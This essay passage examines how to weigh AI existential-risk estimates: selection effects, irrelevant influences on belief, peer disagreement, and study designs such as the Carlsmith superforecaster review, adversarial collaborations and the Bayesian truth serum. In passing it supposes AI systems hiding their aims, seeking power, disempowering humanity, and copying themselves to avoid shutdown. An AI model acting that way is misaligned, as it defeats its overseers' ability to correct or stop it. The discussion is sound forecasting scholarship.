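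How a warning reached the reader also matters. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists, and 3% of them would be worried if a hazard were serious, compared with 1% if it were not. If a pollster picks one at random and she is worried, that result is three times as likely if the hazard is serious, so the reader's credence rises from 5% to 14%. If a journalist searches the field for a worried scientist, the journalist will find one either way, because there would be about 300 if the hazard were serious and about 100 if it were not. Finding her should therefore not change the reader's credence, however sincere and distinguished she is.

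All these ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Readers also can't multiply a separate ratio for each specialist they hear from, because the specialists' errors are correlated.

### When the reasons make the speaker irrelevant

Yudkowsky has argued that a good enough argument "screens off" the authority of the person who gives it. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence persuades the experts. Someone who knows only that experts believe the claim can infer that such evidence probably exists. But someone who has examined all of it learns nothing more from the experts' agreement, just as a person who can see a sprinkler running doesn't need to know its timetable to judge whether the path is wet. In symbols:

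P(claim | reasons, expert's belief) = P(claim | reasons)

Once we know an expert's reasons, their salary, friends and temperament also give us no further evidence about whether they are right. For example, anyone who reads Feynman's explanation can see what was wrong with NASA's safety factor for the Shuttle's eroding seals without knowing whether he disliked managers.

This works only if the reader has all the expert's reasons and can judge them. Experts rarely write down everything that persuaded them. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert's authority always counts for something, because a good expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence, and may judge one step of an argument by an intuition that took thirty years to develop.

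Most people who read about existential risk can't judge the technical arguments. A retired teacher may understand how training could teach an AI system to hide its aims but have no idea whether it really does. She has to treat the explanation almost as testimony and ask who is giving it. A reader who can check three steps of a five-step argument needs to consider the speaker's background only for the other two.

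### The search for arguments

A reader who can judge every argument may still reach the wrong conclusion, because people choose which arguments to look for. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised this problem about AI risk, where much more effort has gone into finding reasons to expect a catastrophe than reasons to doubt one.

Suppose there are ten arguments that a hazard is serious and ten that it isn't, all independent and equally strong. Each argument that it is serious doubles the odds, and each argument that it isn't halves them, so a reader who started at 5% and knew all twenty would stay at 5%. But researchers have looked mainly for reasons to worry, and have found six arguments that the hazard is serious and only two that it isn't. A reader who starts at 5% and weighs those eight correctly will multiply the odds by 16 and arrive at 46%.

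*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a possible real case. Some early writers on AI expected a fast take-off, in which AI systems would go from modest to vastly superhuman abilities in a very short time. The post argues that a very high credence in this would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its advocates had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. Other writers later published the case for a slower take-off, and a number of people moved towards it, though the post doesn't claim a consensus against fast take-off. A careful reader in 2005 could have assessed every published argument fairly and still been too confident, because the case for a slower take-off had not yet been published.

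The search for arguments matters less when an argument is conclusive. A proof is still valid if the mathematician spent twenty years hoping the theorem was true. The search matters most for suggestive arguments, such as analogies and plausible stories about the future, which make up most of the debate about extinction. Before being impressed by one, a reader can ask how good the best argument would probably be if the claim were false and clever people had spent years trying to support it.

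The imbalance can also favour the conclusion that something is safe. When newspapers asked whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, most people who understood the physics wanted the experiment to go ahead, so they had more reason to look for proofs of safety than for flaws in them.

### People who learn why they believe something

Estimators can ask the same questions about themselves. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on how the world is. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.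 He would probably have rejected it himself if he had gone to Harvard.

Philosophers call Oxford an irrelevant influence on Cohen's belief, because it affected what he believed but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Every belief has some irrelevant influences. If they were always a reason for doubt, nobody could be confident of anything, but it would be equally strange if they were never a reason for doubt.

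White (2010, *You just believe that because*) distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. In his example, a man believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief, whereas studying at Oxford could cause a belief but not justify it. According to Vavova (2016, *Irrelevant Influences*), White thinks that learning that a belief has a cause that doesn't justify it is troubling only because of what else we learn, such as that equally well-informed people disagree.

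In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argued that the answer depends on whether the influence made people break their own standards of reasoning. His example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to suffer from a lack of oxygen. This can impair her reasoning while she still feels clear-headed, so she should trust the calculation much less, even if it is flawless. If Oxford led its students to accept their teachers' bad arguments, Cohen was in the pilot's position.

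But Oxford might have taught him different standards, which he then applied correctly. In that case, Elga thought, Cohen could keep his belief and consider himself lucky. He imagined a woman whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby and, because of how it landed, gave her a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive. Whatever opinion about God she ends up with will be partly due to the coin. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion shaped in this way, she could never reasonably accept that the coin toss had shaped her considered view, even after watching a video of it.

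In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter replied that people who have met their own standards may still lack an explanation of why those standards would lead them to the truth. Suppose God gave someone their standards of reasoning. They would be reassured to learn that he had chosen the correct ones out of kindness, and disturbed to learn that he had picked them by tossing coins. If he had tossed coins, their being right would be an unexplained coincidence, which is a reason for them to be less confident that they are right.

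Vavova thinks we need good reason to believe we are mistaken before we lower our confidence, and this reason must not depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which people read data about whether pets help sick elderly patients. The researchers then reveal that they used hidden images to push half of the participants towards one reading of the data. A participant can't conclude that she was in the other half because pets obviously help, since that assumes the disputed belief. She has a 50% chance of having been manipulated, so she should become less confident. The researchers might also have been manipulated at some time, but they have no particular reason to think so.

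Suppose Maya has worked at an AI safety institute for three years and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She suspects she would say 5% if she had joined a robotics laboratory instead and read the same arguments.

| Philosopher | What Maya should ask | When her confidence in 20% should fall |
|---|---|---|
| White | Do capable people who know the same arguments disagree with me? | When they do, wherever she happens to work |
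| Elga | Have I accepted arguments from colleagues that I would call weak if I heard them from strangers? | When she probably has |
| Schechter | Can I explain why people at my institute would tend to get this right? | When she has no explanation |
| Vavova | Leaving aside the arguments about AI, do I have good reason to think that working here distorts people's judgment? | When she does, and in proportion to how good the reason is |

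Schechter's test is hard to pass in this field, because neither Maya nor the roboticists get any feedback on their estimates of extinction.

Vavova's test makes the best use of the evidence about estimators, because Maya can assess that evidence without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Worried people are more likely to join institutes like hers, and an hour of discussion can raise newcomers' estimates. But the robotics laboratory might have distorted her judgment too, because people who build a technology have reasons to think it safe. Vavova similarly says that Cohen could have kept his belief if he had known that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic than Oxford's and so more likely to mislead students.

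Vavova also warns that people can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them. If Maya knows only that the institute may have biased her, she can't tell whether to move up or down from 20%. If she thinks the institute is equally likely to have misled her or taught her something true, she could settle on 12.5%, halfway between 5% and 20%. A NASA manager who realised that managers gave much lower estimates than engineers would have had to raise their own.

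Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief gives someone a reason to investigate further but not to give up the belief. Maya could respond less drastically by keeping her 20% for now and spending a month with the roboticists.

### Disagreement between peers

Two people are epistemic peers about a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less sure of their answers. Philosophers who defend the rival "steadfast" view think the friend who did the sum correctly may remain as confident as before, because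 the evidence supports her answer.

It is less clear who counts as a peer on a subject like extinction, or what peers should do when they disagree about it. In a 2007 paper, Elga defended giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, but he thought this rule would seldom apply to messy disagreements such as the one about abortion. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side has reason to regard the other as a peer.

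This may help explain why the experts and superforecasters in the XPT barely moved towards each other. They disagreed about extinction, and also about how fragile civilisation is and how quickly the world economy could grow. An expert who thought a superforecaster was wrong about all of these could give little weight to the superforecaster's opinion on extinction.

Vavova's requirement of independence rules out some of the reasons each side might give for discounting the other. An expert can't dismiss superforecasters because their extinction estimates are too low, since that is the point in dispute, but she can say that their records come from questions that resolved within about two years. A superforecaster can point out that the experts were partly recruited from a community that already worried about extinction, but can't argue that anyone who says 20% must be a poor forecaster. Each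 side has one good independent reason to trust the other less, but neither reason is strong enough to justify ignoring the other completely.

Outsiders have no estimate of their own to defend, but they have to decide whose to trust. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the lower-quartile answer was 1%, the median 10% and the upper quartile 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania looked at these results and argued that people can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there is none here. An outsider who treats those three answers as the opinions of equally reliable people would get 12% from the ordinary mean and about 7% from averaging the log-odds. To do better, the outsider needs a reason to trust some researchers more than others, and facts about the estimators may be the only reasons available.

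### Discounting one side

The easiest mistake to make is looking for bias only in people one disagrees with. Suppose a reader with a credence of 5% hears a warning with a likelihood ratio of 9 and a reassurance with one of 1/9. The reader then learns that both speakers had strong incentives to say what they said, which should reduce the ratios to 1.5 and 1/1.5.

| What the reader does | Resulting credence |
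|---|---|
| Trusts both speakers fully | 5% |
| Discounts only the warning | 0.9% |
| Discounts only the reassurance | 24% |
| Discounts both | 5% |

Two readers who hear the same speakers can end up at 0.9% and 24% after each makes a correction that is reasonable by itself. In a 2002 study, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people thought they were less prone to a range of biases than the average American, so most readers probably won't notice when bias affects which correction they make.

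Treating both sides fairly means asking the same questions about each, even if the answers lead us to discount one more because it is more selected or has more to gain. Ron Fouchier would probably have defended his influenza research whether or not it was safe, so his reassurance is weak evidence. But the people who accused him of understating the danger were campaigning for a moratorium, and would probably have warned about it either way. The strongest objection to his estimate was that nobody had measured several of the safety factors in it, a problem that would have been just as serious if someone disinterested had made the calculation.

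If an AI company has a motive to exaggerate the danger of its products, its reassurances should count for more, as the worried scientist's did. Some critics of AI companies discount everything the companies say, treating warnings as advertising and reassurances as attempts to avoid regulation. They can discount both only if they think what a company says has almost nothing to do with how dangerous its products are.

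### Correcting twice

Readers can also correct for a bias that the estimator has already corrected for. Suppose a researcher would put a risk at 40% from her own reading, but knows that her colleagues are unusually worried and may have influenced her, so she publishes 20%, which divides her odds by about 2.7. A reader who also knows this about her colleagues and divides the odds by 2.7 again will arrive at 8.6%.

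The same thing can happen with assumptions about the future. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasts of AI risk probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Someone who lowers such a forecast further because regulation seems likely has counted the regulation twice. If they then conclude that regulation is unnecessary because the risk is so low, they have used the policy's expected effect as an argument against it.

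Using several names for one bias has the same effect. In the XPT, the experts' estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, eight times the superforecasters' estimate. A critic might attribute this gap to self-selection and divide the experts' estimate by eight. If the critic then divides by eight for funding and by eight again for groupthink, citing the same gap each time, the estimate falls to about 0.006%, less than a sixtieth of the superforecasters' own. Self-selection, funding and groupthink may all be real, but together they can't explain more than the whole gap.

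## Study designs that reduce the effect of who is asked

Readers who adjust an estimate for bias usually have to guess how much to adjust it. Researchers choose whom to ask and how, so they can use study designs that prevent or measure a particular bias.

### Following up people who didn't reply

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and 1,500 of them (15%) answer a survey. Of those 1,500, 600 (40%) are concerned about extinction.

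| | In the field | Replied | Concerned among those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 6,000 | 1,200 | 540 (45%) |
| Company researchers | 4,000 | 300 | 60 (20%) |

Weighting is the easiest correction for non-response. If company researchers make up 40% of the field but only 20% of the replies, and university researchers make up the rest, an analyst counts each company answer twice and each university answer as three quarters of an answer. If 20% of the company respondents and 45% of the university respondents are concerned, weighting lowers the overall share who are concerned from 40% to 35%.

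But weighting assumes that, among both university and company researchers, those who replied hold similar views to those who didn't. If worried researchers in both groups were more likely to reply, 35% is still too high.

To find out, the survey team can pick 200 of the 8,500 non-respondents at random and try very hard to reach them, with phone calls, a shorter questionnaire and perhaps $500 each. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out this method in 1946. Suppose 160 of the 200 answer and 40 of those (25%) are concerned. The corrected share for the whole field is then

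0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25% = 27%

Because the follow-up sample is small, the 95% margin of error runs from about 22% to 33%. Another 40 people never answered. The corrected share would be 23% if none of them were concerned and 40% if all of them were. That range is still much narrower than the 6% to 91% that the ESPAI's replies allowed without any follow-up.

Sending another reminder to all 8,500 non-respondents would be cheaper but much less useful, because it would mostly bring in those most eager to take part. People may also answer differently by phone than online, so the team should give some of the original respondents the same phone interview.

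Following up with people who did not answer a survey cannot correct for who entered the field, because even if every pandemic researcher replied, they would all be people who chose to study pandemics.

### Paying people with good records to study the arguments

Researchers can reduce self-selection by recruiting people for their forecasting record instead of their interest in a risk, then paying them to study that risk. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited forecasters this way to study a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work.

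Carlsmith's report divides the danger into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. He compares his probabilities with the superforecasters' medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 65% | 80% |
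| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. The last three multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. Their overall estimate was therefore lower mostly because they doubted that powerful AI would defeat humanity, not because they doubted that it was possible or hard to make safe.

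The last premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith points out, and good forecasters have no obvious advantage on it. The structure of the report may also have influenced the answers. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. They said 6% when asked instead about a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming human-level AI by 2070.

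Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. The written reviews didn't persuade him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, their lower numbers should reduce it.

The review is some evidence against the idea that funders get the numbers they want, since Open Philanthropy paid for it and the resulting estimate was one-fifth of its own analyst's. But a good record on short-range questions is only weak evidence of skill at estimating small, distant risks. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the superforecasters' estimates changed because of what they read.

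### Assigning people to study at random

A stronger design would randomly assign people to study the subject. Suppose researchers recruit 126 engineers with no particular interest in extinction and ask each to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. They then pay a random half to study that risk for 80 hours and the other half to study something unrelated, such as tax policy, and ask everyone for a new estimate. Worried people are no more likely to be in one half than the other, so a large difference in how the two groups' estimates change is probably due to studying AI risk.

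If specialists estimate the risk at 10% and the engineers' estimate rises from 1% to 10% after they study it, studying the subject could by itself explain the specialists' concern. If the engineers stay at 1%, selection becomes a much better explanation, although 80 hours of study might be too little to reproduce the effect of a career.

The experiment would be affordable. Two groups of 63 engineers would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 in log-odds, for example from 1% to 2.7%, if the engineers' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2. Paying all 126 at $50 an hour would cost about $500,000, roughly twice as much as the Carlsmith review.

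The reading list would be the hardest part to get right, because whoever chooses it could largely determine the result. The researchers could have worried specialists write one list and sceptics another, then assign the lists at random too. They should also follow up people who drop out, and question everyone again months later. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports newcomers' answers only from the evening of the Harvard event, so it can't show whether their increase lasted.

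Researchers have tried parts of this design. Severin Field assigned short texts at random, but people read them for less than five minutes. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had much longer, but they were not randomly assigned. None of the studies described so far combined random assignment with weeks of study. Even a study that combined them would measure how persuasive the arguments are, rather than whether they are true.

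### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree on a method for investigating their disagreement. After the XPT left specialists and superforecasters far apart, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the results:

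| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 (nine superforecasters, two specialists) | 11 (all specialists) |
| Median time spent over eight weeks | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about 8% on the log-odds scale, but not all of the narrowing was due to persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

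The sceptics spent two full working weeks on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort or misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and concerned participants less worried if it didn't. Yet participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

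An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why even a good crux makes so little difference. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks some alarming event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The sceptic's estimate will rise to 3.4% if the event happens and fall to 0.4% if it doesn't. The question is informative, but neither answer brings the sceptic's estimate of the risk close to 20%.

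The two sides also expected different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Economic growth and many measures of AI ability, though often debated, would have persuaded few participants. Participants on both sides expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which could be sensible deference or the start of a cascade in which people copy each other's views.

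The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed more about the distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for sceptics, 88% for the concerned). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, compared with 2450 for the median sceptic.

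A commenter on the institute's summary said that an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, and that superforecasters have less to lose by changing their minds than AI safety researchers do. The point about motives is fair, but the sceptics tended to assume from the start that the world changes slowly, as people chosen for short-range forecasting probably would.

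This stubbornness may not be unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars about their own adversarial collaborations, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many of those scholars could test their disagreement with an experiment, which nobody can do for extinction.

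The design also does not measure how common each view is. The institute recruited equal numbers from each side, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned participants. An average of all 22 answers would mostly reflect those recruitment choices.

### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method the XPT later used for its long-range questions. It proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

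Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after weeks of modelling. If all three write zero, they all win, and none of them gains by working harder alone. But if they know that at least one of them will always do the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, the others have to do it too in order to win.

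In Karger's experiment with members of the public, people paid for correctly predicting superforecasters' answers did as well as those paid for accuracy when giving a single best guess, but slightly worse when giving a range of possible outcomes. Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how various government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The forecasters' answers converged, and the researchers think the teams' recommendations look good in hindsight. But the convergence is weak evidence of accuracy because the forecasters had an incentive to match one another.

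The method can reward agreement at the expense of truth whenever a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best answer is

(α × her own belief + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

If a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and π is four times α, she should say 2.8%. If the organisers raise the prize until π is 19 times α, she should say about 1.5%. A larger prize makes people work harder, but it also moves her answer further from what she believes. This problem doesn't arise in the model because everyone's information is assumed to be unbiased, so her best guess about the others' answers is her own belief.

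Karger and colleagues suggest using forecasters with strong records, who should have little reason to expect bias from one another. They also recommend large teams, so that useful information is unlikely to stay private. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help if everyone has read the same misleading book. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer on which people can converge without communicating, but they can converge just as well on a famous estimate.

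Answers to such questions are also easy to misread. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected a report that had presented one result as an ordinary probability. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most resembles a "rapid" progress scenario. An expert could be certain of that and still think the scenario very unlikely.

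### The Bayesian truth serum

People who think they are in the minority have a reason to hide their view if they earn money for agreeing with others. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way round this in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many people will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

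score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 100 experts say whether they think a hazard is serious.

| | Experts who say "serious" | Experts who say "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 60 |
| Predicted share for "serious" | 50% | 20% |
| Predicted share for "not serious" | 50% | 80% |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "serious" is 0.5^0.4 × 0.2^0.6, or about 29%. The actual share is 40%, so the score is ln(0.40/0.29), or about 0.33. "Not serious" scores about −0.10, because 60% chose it and the geometric mean of the predictions is about 66%. The minority answer scores higher because more people gave it than the group predicted.

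The method depends on people using their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A worried expert expects worry to be more common than her unworried colleagues do, so she expects "serious" to be more common than the group's average prediction. An unworried expert expects the same of "not serious", so each does best, on average, by answering honestly.

Weaver and Prelec's *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013) tested this by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In one experiment with 133 people, some earned 10 cents per item they claimed to know. Those who could also win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, but about as many real ones. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues' *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*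 (2017) found that the method also improved honesty in much larger online surveys.

The truth serum could therefore reduce careless answers and the temptation to hide an embarrassing opinion, but it can't show whether an honest answer is correct. Suppose 20 of the unworried experts watch a frightening film, change their answer to "serious", and make the same predictions as the other worried experts. The score for "serious" rises from 0.33 to 0.55, although nobody has learned anything about the hazard.

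Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone reversed both their answers and their predictions, they would get the same scores. The theory also assumes that people with the same opinion make the same predictions, which they rarely do.

### Cheap measures

Some useful precautions take little effort. Since the public's median fell sharply when FRI changed the response format, a survey team could randomly assign half its respondents to answer in percentages and half to answer as "1 in X", then publish both medians. This would stop readers from trusting either number too much, though it wouldn't show which format was better.

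Organisers can also collect estimates before any discussion and publish them next to the final ones. Good Judgment's superforecasters first reviewed Carlsmith's report individually, then discussed it as a team and revised their forecasts. Carlsmith published a spreadsheet of the individual forecasts, so readers can see how widely the forecasters disagreed before they saw each other's answers. Estimates collected before discussion can still reflect influences from before the study.

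Disclosure helps readers judge an estimate if it covers both who paid and how respondents were found. Rosenberg and colleagues state that their funder's staff recommended some of the concerned participants. This matters more for interpreting the concerned group's 20% estimate than the size of the grant does. Open Philanthropy published its contract for the Carlsmith review, although it says it doesn't usually publish such agreements.

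But readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to adjust a number, and disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.
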